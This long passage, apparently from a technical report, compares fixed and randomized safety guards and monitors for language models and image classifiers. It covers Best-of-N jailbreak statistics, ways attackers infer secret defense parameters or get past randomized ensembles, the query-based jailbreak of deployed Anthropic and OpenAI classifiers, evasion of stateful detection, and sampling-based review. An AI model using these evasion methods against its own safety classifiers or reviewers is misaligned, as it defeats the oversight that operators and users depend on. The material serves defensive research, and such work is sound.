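As the true lead shrinks, the shown lead shrinks on the upper branch and grows on the lower one. Each interval consists of narrow stripes that alternate between the branches, so a tiny change in the true lead can switch the branch. The table uses the settings from the experiments, *τ* = 6 and *h* = 0.3, with 50 stripes in each interval.

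| True lead | Branch | Shown lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Upper | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | Lower | 0.66 |

An attacker who moves from 4.1 to 4.0 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. Every later improvement within the interval then looks like a setback, so an attack that accepts only smaller values gets stuck. Reversing direction doesn't help, because the two branches then swap roles. An earlier defense, AAA-linear, used a smoother rule that only reversed the slope. With that defense, the WideResNet classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 73.4 to 22.2 per cent when the attacker learned to change direction after getting stuck.

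Fu and colleagues also tested a random form, which picks a branch by coin toss for each query. The table gives the percentage of images that WideResNet still labelled correctly under four versions of Square Attack.

| What the attacker accepts | Random noise on the input (0.02) | Dashed Line, random | Dashed Line, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only improvements | 53.3 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| Sometimes a worse result | 53.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
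| Worse results, less often as the attack goes on | 56.2 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| Improvements, then the reverse when stuck | 55.7 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

On this classifier, the fixed and random forms performed almost equally, and both did better than the random noise defense under every version of the attack. The two forms also performed almost equally on two other classifiers.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless recommend the fixed form, because an attacker can expose the random one by repeating a query. If the same picture gets two different values, the larger one must come from the upper branch, which rises and falls with the true lead. The attacker can then ignore the lower branch and search normally. Fu and colleagues estimate that this takes five queries per picture on average, but with a fair coin it takes three, because the first query gives one value and it takes two more, on average, to get the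 other. None of the four attacks in the table repeated queries this way, so the random form's results overstate its strength.

The fixed form has its own weakness. It follows from the formulas that an attacker who knows *τ* and *h* can calculate the true lead from the shown one. Within an interval, the upper branch always gives values above *b* + *hτ* and the lower branch gives values below it, so the attacker can tell which branch produced a value. For example, a shown lead of 0.60 is below 1.8, so it comes from the lower branch, and the true lead is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. The attackers in the experiments didn't try this either. The defense depends on keeping these two permanent numbers secret, and an attacker may be able to work them out from enough answers.

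The Dashed Line Defense, like any defense that changes only scores, does nothing against attackers who see only verdicts, so it does little to protect most guards on language models.

### Rewording as a form of retry

A fixed guard is immune only to exact repeats, because it treats even a trivial rewording as a new input.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which tested models that are now several generations old. They sent randomly altered versions of each harmful request until one worked or they reached a limit. The share of requests that succeeded, *S*, rose with the number of versions, *N*, approximately following the power law −log *S* = *aN*⁻ᵇ. Using results from the first 1,000 text versions, they predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

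They also separated the effect of varied inputs from that of random answers. At temperature 0, sending the same request 500 times gained very little. Altered versions of the request still worked at temperature 0, though their success rates on text were 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. An attacker can therefore supply the variation that a fixed system lacks. Luck also mattered, since text versions that had succeeded once at temperature 1 succeeded again only about 30 per cent of the time on average.

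Repeating the exact same request works better when a model samples its answers normally. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged harmful requests. Judged by hand, about 42 per cent of the requests produced at least one real success. An automatic check for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, because each request had at least one answer without such a phrase, even if that answer was useless.

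### Why success grows slowly with more tries

If every request had the same chance of passing, almost all would pass after enough tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the slower growth in the share that pass from differences between requests. They assume that each request has its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not passed after *N* tries then falls roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ, where a small *α* means that many requests have pass rates close to zero.

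When *α* is 0.4 and the distribution's other parameter, *β*, is 4, the average pass rate is about 9 per cent. If every request had that rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would fail on all 100 tries. Under the Beta distribution, 26 per cent fail on all 100 tries and 11 per cent fail on all 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

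In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that attack success grows with repeated tries according to a fixed power law. In tests on five small open models, the exponent changed with the number of tries. Biroli's model assumes fewer extremely resistant requests, so the attacker's failure rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power law predicts. If that is right, a forecast from a small test could make a guard look safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

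The result also depends on how much the tries differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves, and recommends that testers report how much their tries varied.

### Comparing fixed and sampled verdicts directly

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two guards that ask a language model whether a request is harmful. SAGE has the protected model judge the request and answer it in a single reply, so its verdict can change from one try to the next. SelfDefend asks a separate model at temperature 0, so its verdict stays the same. The attacker disguised each of 100 harmful requests in one fixed way and sent it 100 times. The table shows how many requests succeeded at least once, first with the protected model at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

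| Protected model | No guard | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness reduced successes against SAGE by 44 to 100 per cent, compared with 12 to 24 per cent for the unguarded models. Many of the requests that got past SAGE therefore did so because its verdict varied. On the largest model, the difference between the two guards could be due to chance. Even with its varying verdict, SAGE at temperature 1 let through fewer requests than SelfDefend on Gemma and Qwen.

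Another comparison on Gemma shows that a defense can stop more individual tries than its rival and still let more requests through when attackers try repeatedly. SAGE stopped 99.8 per cent of individual tries and a fixed classifier stopped 95.6 per cent, but over 100 tries per request, 12 requests got past SAGE and 10 got past the classifier.

The fixed classifier did much worse when the attacker varied the text. On the smaller Llama model, 13 of the 100 requests succeeded when the attacker repeated one disguised version, and 57 succeeded when the attacker changed the wording under the disguise each time. Zhang and colleagues argue that each different text gives the attacker a new test of the classifier's boundary, provided it varies something the classifier is sensitive to.

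They also tried to reduce the attacker's variations to a single text by standardising characters, capitals and spaces, but all 100 versions of each request remained different. A keyed guard that standardised text in the same way would have given each version a separate draw.

### Which conditions favour each side

The table compares the average number of queries in three simplified attacks, assuming that failed tries carry no penalty. In the first, the attacker needs 10,000 queries to find a way past the fixed guard and wants one success. In the second, finding a way past it takes 500 queries and the attacker wants 1,000 successes, as a spammer might. In the third, the attacker rewords the request at random, and 2 per cent of the versions pass the fixed guard.

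| Attack | Fixed guard | Guard reverses any verdict 10% of the time | Guard reverses 30% of verdicts, only near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search, one success | 10,000 | 10 | 62,500 |
| Short search, 1,000 successes | 1,500 | 1,900 | 4,100 |
| Random rewording, one success | 50 | 9 | 50 |

The last column applies when the original request is too far from the boundary to pass by luck and the rewordings also fall outside the noisy band. Then noise near the boundary greatly hinders an attacker who has to make many small comparisons. If the original request is already inside the band, the attacker can repeat it until it passes, so the fixed guard does better.

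Adding noise to every verdict helps the defender only slightly, and only in the second attack. The spammer still has to search for a message that passes reliably, while an attacker who needs one success can rely on luck.

In the third attack, noise near the boundary makes no difference, because the attacker jumps across the band without measuring where it is. Many attacks on text are probably closer to this case than to the step-by-step searches used on images. The operator would gain more by making the guard detect more rewordings. Halving the share of rewordings that pass, from 2 to 1 per cent, would double the average number of tries from 50 to 100.

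## Do random monitors resist adaptive attackers better?

Besides adding noise to an input, a threshold or a verdict, a monitor can use chance to decide how each request is judged. It might pick one of several classifiers at random for each request, or send a random share of traffic to a careful reviewer, such as a person or a large language model, and let the rest through. With random classifiers, an attacker can keep trying until a lucky draw lets a request pass. With random review, repeated attempts raise the attacker's risk of being caught, because each violation might be reviewed.

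### Two classifiers with different blind spots

Suppose a monitor has two classifiers, A and B, and each tends to miss harmful requests that the other catches. An attacker can write a request that exploits A's weakness or one that exploits B's. The table shows how often each kind gets through.

| | Monitor uses A | Monitor uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Request aimed at A | 80% | 20% |
| Request aimed at B | 20% | 60% |

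If the monitor always uses A, the attacker aims at A and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it always uses B, the attacker aims at B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the monitor instead uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, a request aimed at A succeeds with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), and one aimed at B with probability 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.4, both come to 44 per cent, so the attacker can do no better than that. At any other *p*, one of the two requests succeeds more than 44 per cent of the time.

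Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because the operator would switch classifiers once the attacker adapted, and the attacker would then adapt again. Randomizing still protects the operator if the attacker knows that *p* is 0.4, as long as the draw for each request stays secret and outside the attacker's control.

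*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) derives randomized classifiers in this way for a more general game, in which one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues studied a version with infinitely many possible classifiers and attacks. The attacker can change each input slightly, but receives a small penalty for every input changed or for the size of the changes. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better when each defense faces the best attack against it.

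To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, then finds the classifier that copes best with that attack, and uses the new classifier for a random minority of inputs. An attack that fools only one of the two classifiers then works only part of the time. In a small example from Pinot and colleagues, an attacker could succeed against an ordinary classifier at 8 points. Adversarial training, which moves the boundary, stopped 5 of those attacks but created 4 new ones, leaving 7. The random mixture made 6 of the old attacks work only half the time and added 3 new ones that also worked half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

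They then built a mixture of two classifiers for small pictures. An adversarially trained classifier handled 80 per cent of inputs, and a second, trained on pictures altered to fool the first, handled the rest. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 55 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the adversarially trained classifier alone, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83 to 80 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy under attack rose from 26 to 40 per cent.

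Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides may randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) showed that it always has at least approximate equilibria.

### When a fixed combination does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mixture gains. They define the risk of a classifier as the share of inputs it gets wrong when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each one. For a mixture,

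risk = average risk of its classifiers − average matching penny gap.

The gap is named after matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. For a given input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool, minus the highest probability of fooling the drawn classifier with any single change. If A and B are equally likely and the attacker could fool either one, but no single change fools both, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one change fools both, the gap is zero.

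Choosing a classifier at random can greatly reduce the risk under attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a set of points on which every straight-line classifier has a risk of at least one third, while choosing between two such classifiers with equal probability has a risk of one quarter. In an extreme case with infinitely many classifiers, an attacker can always fool any one of them, but no single change to an input fools two. Choosing among them at random therefore reduces the risk from 1 to 0.

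But some mixtures don't reduce risk. The filter from the earlier examples, whose threshold varies between 0.4 and 0.6, is a mixture of filters with different thresholds. A rewording that lowers a request's score to 0.45 gets past every threshold above 0.45, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which filter to target. The matching penny gap is zero, and the random threshold can't have a lower risk than the best fixed one.

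A more general result holds for classifiers with only two possible outputs, such as a guard that either allows or blocks. Any randomized guard blocks input *x* with some probability *h*(*x*), and it can be converted into a deterministic guard that blocks *x* whenever *h*(*x*) is above some cut-off. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the random guard's risk is at least the average risk of these deterministic guards over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, so at least one cut-off gives a deterministic guard that is at least as robust as the random one. The deterministic guard is a weighted vote if the random guard chooses among several classifiers, and a form of randomized smoothing if the random guard adds noise to the input.

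When A and B are equally likely to be chosen, the only voting rules to consider are blocking a request if either classifier flags it and blocking it only if both do. Suppose each classifier flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, and they never flag the same ones. Blocking on either flag then stops every attack that evades only one classifier, but it also blocks 2 per cent of harmless requests. Requiring both flags blocks no harmless requests but lets all of those attacks through. Choosing a classifier at random stops half of those attacks and blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests. One of the two voting rules therefore does at least as well as random choice, whichever error matters more to the operator.

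The proof adds both kinds of error into one total, though, and operators often have a fixed limit on false alarms. An operator who can block at most 1 per cent of harmless requests would have to make A and B less sensitive to use the first vote, and random choice may then be a useful compromise.

This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who found a better mixture for every deterministic classifier. The results differ because their attacker is penalized for every change, while the attacker in the later proof faces no penalty for changes within the allowed size. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two.

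The result for two outputs also doesn't extend to three or more, where a random classifier can be strictly better than any deterministic one. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study these cases and conclude that randomization can matter a great deal. A monitor that can allow a request, block it or ask a person has three outputs, so the proof for two doesn't apply to it.

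Both proofs concern the average error on a single try, so they do not cover the persistent attacker in Lucas and colleagues' retry argument.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to replace a random classifier with a fixed one, for critical decisions in which the same input should always get the same label. The defender makes a set of random draws once, then labels every input by majority vote over them. With enough draws, the fixed classifier almost always performs about as well under attack as the random one. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. For example, there are 50,000²⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 216. The defender would need some constant multiple of 216 draws, which is feasible for a small classifier but takes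 a lot of compute for a large one.

### Attacks that fool several classifiers

Two years after Pinot and colleagues published their results, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the measured gain came from a weak attack. Pinot and colleagues had followed the usual advice for random defenses and attacked the average of the two classifiers' errors, which they could compute exactly because there were only two.

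But the average can point in a direction that works against neither classifier. Suppose a change of the allowed size fools A if it goes left and B if it goes up. Either change would fool a random choice between the two classifiers half the time. An attack on the average moves diagonally and may reach the size limit before it crosses either boundary. The tester then records a success for the defense, even though two working attacks exist. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaged attack can miss a successful change for simple linear classifiers.

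Their own attack targets the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defense uses most. It adjusts the change to the picture to fool that classifier, and keeps the adjustment only if the defense's average accuracy does not rise. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly under attack. The pairs follow Pinot and colleagues' method, and the single classifier is the adversarially trained one in each pair.

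| Pictures | Single classifier | Random pair, averaged attack | Random pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every row, the pair is much more accurate than the single classifier under the old attack but slightly less accurate under the new one. The second classifier has no adversarial training, so it is easy to fool. The pairs used the robust classifier about nine times in ten. If the attack on CIFAR-10 always fooled the second classifier, accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7, or 41.1 per cent, which is close to the measured 40.7. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, the best choice in every case was to use only the robust classifier.

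They also tested three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each one still labelled about 87 per cent of pictures correctly when the attacker had altered them to fool one of the others. A random choice among the three got 43.4 per cent of attacked pictures right under the averaged attack and 14.9 per cent under the new attack. It would have got about two thirds right if each altered picture had fooled only one classifier, but under the new attack each picture fooled more than two of the three on average. So even if attacks aimed at one classifier rarely work on another, a single change may still fool both.

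These results concern particular ways of training classifiers and don't refute the theory. In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the same two researchers derived the conditions under which a random ensemble is useful and described a training method, BARRE, that produces ensembles able to withstand strong attacks. They still found a considerable gap between what such ensembles could achieve in theory and what theirs achieved in practice.

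### Choosing one classifier or running both

Suppose a monitor has two classifiers, A and B, and an attacker has a request that evades A but not B. If the monitor picks one classifier at random each time, with equal probability, the request passes half the time. The chance that it passes at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If the monitor runs both classifiers and blocks the request when either flags it, the request never passes.

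An operator can also assign each account one classifier and keep using it for that account. The table compares these designs, again assuming that each classifier flags 1 per cent of harmless requests.

| Design | Passes on first try | Passes within five tries | Classifier runs per request | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random choice for every request | 50% | 97% | 1 | 1% |
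| One classifier per account, attacker stays on one account | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| One classifier per account, attacker opens a new account for each try | 50% | 97% | 1 | 1% |
| Both classifiers, block on either flag | 0% | 0% | 2 | Up to 2% |

Running both doubles the computing the guard needs, which is often small compared with what the rest of the system uses. False alarms are likely to be the bigger problem. They double only if A and B flag entirely different harmless requests, and the operator can keep the total to 1 per cent by limiting each classifier to half a per cent of harmless requests. Each classifier would then miss more attacks, so the comparison with random choice would be closer than the table suggests.

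If each account is assigned one classifier at random, an attacker needs a new account for each new draw. This hinders the attacker a great deal if accounts require a verified identity or a payment, but hardly at all if they are free. It also limits how far an attack can spread. If someone perfects a request on an account guarded by classifier A and shares it, the request will fail for people whose accounts use classifier B. With ten classifiers that have separate blind spots, it would work on about a tenth of accounts.

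However, each account then has a fixed guard, so an attacker who only wants success on that account gets consistent answers to every query. The assignment also treats honest users unequally for as long as it lasts. If guard A wrongly blocks a nurse's question about overdoses and guard B does not, a nurse assigned to A never gets an answer, while a colleague assigned to B always does. The operator can at least make the assignment auditable by computing it from the account number and a secret key, as a keyed guard does with the text of a request. Changing the assignment from time to time, as in a moving-target defense, spreads the errors more fairly but gives attackers new chances of being assigned a guard that misses their attack.

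### Evidence from deployed classifiers

There is much less evidence about random choice in commercial language models than in image classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, showed that an attacker who saw only the classifiers' verdicts could defeat those deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took about 660,000 queries against one company's classifiers and 800,000 against the other's. The accounts were exempt from the bans that so many flagged requests would normally bring.

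Davies and colleagues report that Anthropic repeated the attack and shared preliminary findings about defenses. Anthropic found that randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may make the system more robust, even though each is vulnerable by itself. It also found that classifiers that read the model's internal computations may resist the attack better than those that read text, and that training on successful attacks may help detect new ones.

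The finding about random choice fits the two-by-two game, since an attack tailored to one classifier may fail on the other. But the report gives no figures for how much harder the attack became. It also does not compare random choice with running both classifiers at the same rate of false alarms, which is the comparison an operator would need. Davies and colleagues did not test highly stochastic classifiers, so their results show that an attacker with enough queries can defeat fixed classifiers, but not whether random ones would have resisted.

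Similarly trained classifiers are easy to produce and have similar false alarm rates, so users would notice little difference between them. But they probably also share many blind spots, as the copied malware detectors in Rashid and Such's tests did.

### How often safeguards fail together

The benefit of a second classifier depends on how often it misses the same requests as the first. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of harmful requests that A and B miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

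*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The table applies this to two classifiers that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. The last column gives the share that at least one of them misses, because repeating any of those requests will eventually get it past a randomly chosen classifier.

| Correlation of misses | Run both, block on either flag | Random choice, one try | Random choice, unlimited tries |
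|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Diversity between two classifiers helps a monitor that runs both, because few requests get past both. It hurts a monitor that picks one at random if attackers can retry freely, because they can resend a request until the monitor picks a classifier that misses it. The game-theoretic argument for choosing randomly among diverse classifiers therefore holds only if attackers can't retry freely.

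In the table, the requests are fixed in advance. Alotaibi and Ahmed emphasise that real attackers adapt to each safeguard, which makes correlation harder to measure. They tested seven safeguards, including a filter that looks for unlikely text, a trained guard model, two classifiers that read the protected model's internal states, and a method like SmoothLLM. They used an automated search to try to get the protected model, Vicuna, to answer 100 harmful requests. The search adapted to one safeguard at a time.

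For comparison, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and the sets of requests that succeeded in each run had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation measurably different from that, so changing the safeguard had no measurably greater effect on which requests succeeded than running the attack again. Much of the similarity arose because some requests are easier than others whatever the defense. Adjusting for difficulty removed 71 per cent of the correlation among pairs that didn't include the guard model.

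The attack succeeded on 74 per cent of requests with no defense, 65 per cent with the method like SmoothLLM and 3 per cent with the guard model. The other five safeguards made no clear difference. If a monitor picked one of the seven at random and the attacker did as well against each as in these tests, about 63 per cent of attempts would succeed. An attacker who doesn't know which safeguard will run can't adapt to it as closely, so the true figure might be lower, but it would almost certainly be far above the guard model's 3 per cent because most of the other safeguards are weak.

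Even the strong guard model looked weaker against another attacker, a language model that rewrote its own requests. This attacker got 19 per cent of its requests past the guard model with a thirtieth of the search budget. Running all seven safeguards together also led to the refusal of 83 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with the 60 per cent expected from their separate error rates.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found more encouraging results for a second classifier that the attacker doesn't know about. Leong used the GCG attack to get 49 inputs past one classifier, then ran them through another, Llama Guard, which flagged 37 (75.5 per cent). The best alternative flagged 94 per cent. A monitor that ran both the first classifier and Llama Guard would have caught those 37 inputs, while one that chose between the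 two at random would have caught only about 38 per cent of the 49 on each try.

The second classifier was less useful once the attacker knew about it. In a test, an attacker who could see the weights of two related classifiers got past both on 11 of 20 requests. Leong also found no strong evidence that classifiers with different architectures work better together, although a comparison of four models could easily have missed such an effect. An operator should therefore test how often two classifiers miss the same attacks, instead of assuming that different designs miss different attacks.

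Some designs fall between picking one classifier and running them all. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train many small classifiers on different sets of features and use a random few of them for each query. They aim to increase the number of queries an attacker needs, and they report better resistance to evasion with little loss of accuracy. Their data was synthetic, so the results don't show how well the method would work on language.

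### Reviewing a random share of traffic

In random review, the operator checks only a sample of requests, usually because the reviewer is too slow or expensive to check them all. Choosing the sample at random keeps violators from knowing which requests will be reviewed. If the monitor reviewed every tenth request instead, an attacker who worked out the pattern could put violations in the other nine.

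If the monitor reviews each request with probability *r* and the reviewer recognises every violation, the chance of catching at least one of *n* violations is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Reviewing 10 per cent of traffic catches at least one of 20 violations 88 per cent of the time. If the reviewer recognises only 70 per cent of the violations it sees, this falls to 77 per cent. The same formula applies to retries against a random guard, but here each additional attempt raises the defender's chance of success rather than the attacker's.

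This holds only if one discovery is enough to stop the attacker, for instance because the operator can then close the account or block the method. At a review rate of 10 per cent, an attacker commits nine violations on average before a reviewer sees one. If the damage comes from many small violations, as in a spam campaign, stopping the attacker at that point may be good enough. A single decisive violation, such as one large fraudulent payment, has only a 10 per cent chance of being reviewed, and the review prevents the damage only if it happens before the payment goes through.

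Inspection can also deter people. Suppose a violation is worth *g* to the attacker if nobody notices, and costs the attacker *L* if a reviewer catches it. The average gain is (1 − *r*)*g* − *rL*, which is negative when

*r* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

An employee who would lose nine times what they could gain is deterred by any review rate above 10 per cent. A stranger who would lose only a free account worth a quarter of the gain is deterred only above 80 per cent. The same review rate may therefore work well inside a company and badly on a public chatbot. Someone who hides instructions in a web page is even harder to deter, since they may lose nothing when a reviewer finds the instructions.

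The operator also has to decide whether to sample requests or accounts. Reviewing everything from a random tenth of accounts takes about as much work as reviewing a random tenth of all requests, and lets the reviewer see how an account's requests relate to each other. But an attacker who commits all 20 violations from one account then has a 90 per cent chance that nobody looks at any of them, compared with 12 per cent if the monitor samples requests. If the attacker spreads the violations over 20 accounts, the two methods are equally likely to catch at least one.

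### Where to spend the reviews

Sampling everything at the same rate is rarely best. Researchers on security games study how to divide limited guards among targets of different value when an attacker can watch the guards before choosing a target. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and colleagues used this approach to build a program that scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, which began using it in 2007. The police could not cover every road and terminal at once, and attackers could have learned from a regular timetable when each one was unguarded. The program randomized the schedule but covered the more valuable targets more often.

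A monitor can divide its reviews in the same way. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 500 are payments, and the reviewer can check 1,000. An unnoticed violation is worth 10 units to the attacker in a payment and 1 unit in any other action. With a uniform rate of 10 per cent, the attacker targets a payment and gains 9 units on average. The operator does much better by choosing rates that make both kinds of action equally attractive:

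10(1 − *r*₁) = 1(1 − *r*₂), with 500*r*₁ + 9,500*r*₂ = 1,000.

The solution is to review about 91 per cent of payments and 6 per cent of everything else, which reduces the attacker's average gain to 0.94 units without changing the reviewer's workload. If some payments were large enough to be disastrous, the operator would want to review all of those, so protection of the most important actions would not depend on chance.

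This calculation depends on estimates of what attackers want, and a wrong estimate can leave valuable targets with too little review. An operator who considers payments but forgets about file deletions will review 6 per cent of deletions, however valuable they are to an attacker. Reviewing a random sample of every category limits the damage from such mistakes.

A random sample can also measure what a deterministic guard misses, and this use doesn't depend on catching or deterring anyone. Suppose a guard allows 100,000 requests and a reviewer checks a random 10,000 of them, finding 5 violations. The best estimate is that the guard missed about 50, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 16 to 117. An operator who looked only at requests the guard had blocked, or at those that users complained about, could not make this estimate. If the reviewer also saves the 5 requests, engineers can run them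 through the guard again and use them to test its replacement.

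## Would limiting repeated queries make the choice matter less?

Extra queries show an attacker where a fixed guard's boundary lies and give a random guard more chances to make a mistake. Limiting queries therefore weakens the main objection to each kind of guard.

Suppose a random guard wrongly passes 1 per cent of attempts at a harmful request. An attacker capped at *n* tries gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for five tries and 99 per cent for 500. The table compares this guard with a more accurate random one and with a fixed guard that misses 1 per cent of harmful requests.

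| Tries allowed | Random, passes 1% of attempts | Random, passes 0.1% of attempts | Fixed, same text each time | Fixed, new wording each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 1% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 1% | 99.3% |

The last column assumes that each new wording has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing. Wordings of the same request probably tend to pass or fail together, so the true figure for a fixed guard should lie between the last two columns.

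With a cap of five tries, the random guard is at most four percentage points worse than the fixed one. An attacker also learns very little about a fixed guard from five verdicts, since HopSkipJump sends about 100 queries just to estimate its first direction. The choice between the two guards therefore hardly matters under this cap. A more accurate guard can have a looser cap. If only 0.1 per cent of attempts pass, the operator can allow about 50 tries and still keep the risk below 5 per cent.

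But operators usually count queries per account, and an attacker with 100 accounts and five tries on each has 500 tries.

### Rate limits, bans and silence

A rate limit restricts how fast a user can send queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image recognition service then allowed 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, a search of 10,000 queries takes less than six minutes. A limit of 20 an hour would extend the search to about three weeks, but few paying customers would accept such a limit.

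An operator can instead count only blocked requests and ban an account that has too many. Honest users rarely notice such a limit, and it works against retries and boundary searches because both produce many blocks. How well it works depends on how hard or expensive it is to get a new account. The attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, which took hundreds of thousands of queries, would be impractical if the attacker needed a new verified identity after every few blocks.

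Bans also reveal information, because an attacker can work out which query caused one. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying each ban until the account's query count reaches a power of two. If nobody sends more than about a million queries, a ban can then happen at only 21 points, so it reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits of information. However, the attacker can keep using the account until the next of those points, and so may need only half as many accounts.

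If the system never reveals the guard's verdict, an attacker can't work out what a fixed guard lets through. That removes the main reason to use a random guard, but its main weakness remains, because repeated attempts can succeed without feedback. If a random guard passes 1 per cent of attempts, someone who plants the same hidden instruction in 500 emails to an agent still has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one past it.

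A chatbot can't easily hide whether its guard allowed a request, since a useful answer shows that it did. It could give misleading answers to suspected attackers, but *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this takes extra computing and that the system must avoid giving a real attacker a valid answer by mistake. For image classifiers, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) notes that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution, and that a random wrong label for an unaltered picture is already the mistake the attacker wanted.

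### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection uses earlier requests to judge each new one, to spot an attacker who is still searching for an attack that works. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the system stores past queries, measures how similar each new query is to them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

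Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced the method for image classifiers. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The system calculates the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and bans the account if that distance is too small. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures.

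In their tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack always succeeded, but it took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed nearly 300 accounts. They also tried "query blinding", in which the attacker alters each picture, for example by changing its brightness, so that the queries look unrelated but still get useful answers. The best version, which used a neural network to alter the pictures, succeeded 76 per cent of the time and triggered 97 detections.

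Blacklight is designed for attackers who can open as many accounts as they like, so it compares each picture with those from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, divides the picture into short overlapping strips and hashes each strip with a secret random number. It keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint and rejects the picture if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier picture. The secret number works like the key in a keyed guard, so an outsider can't predict which strips the fingerprint will include.

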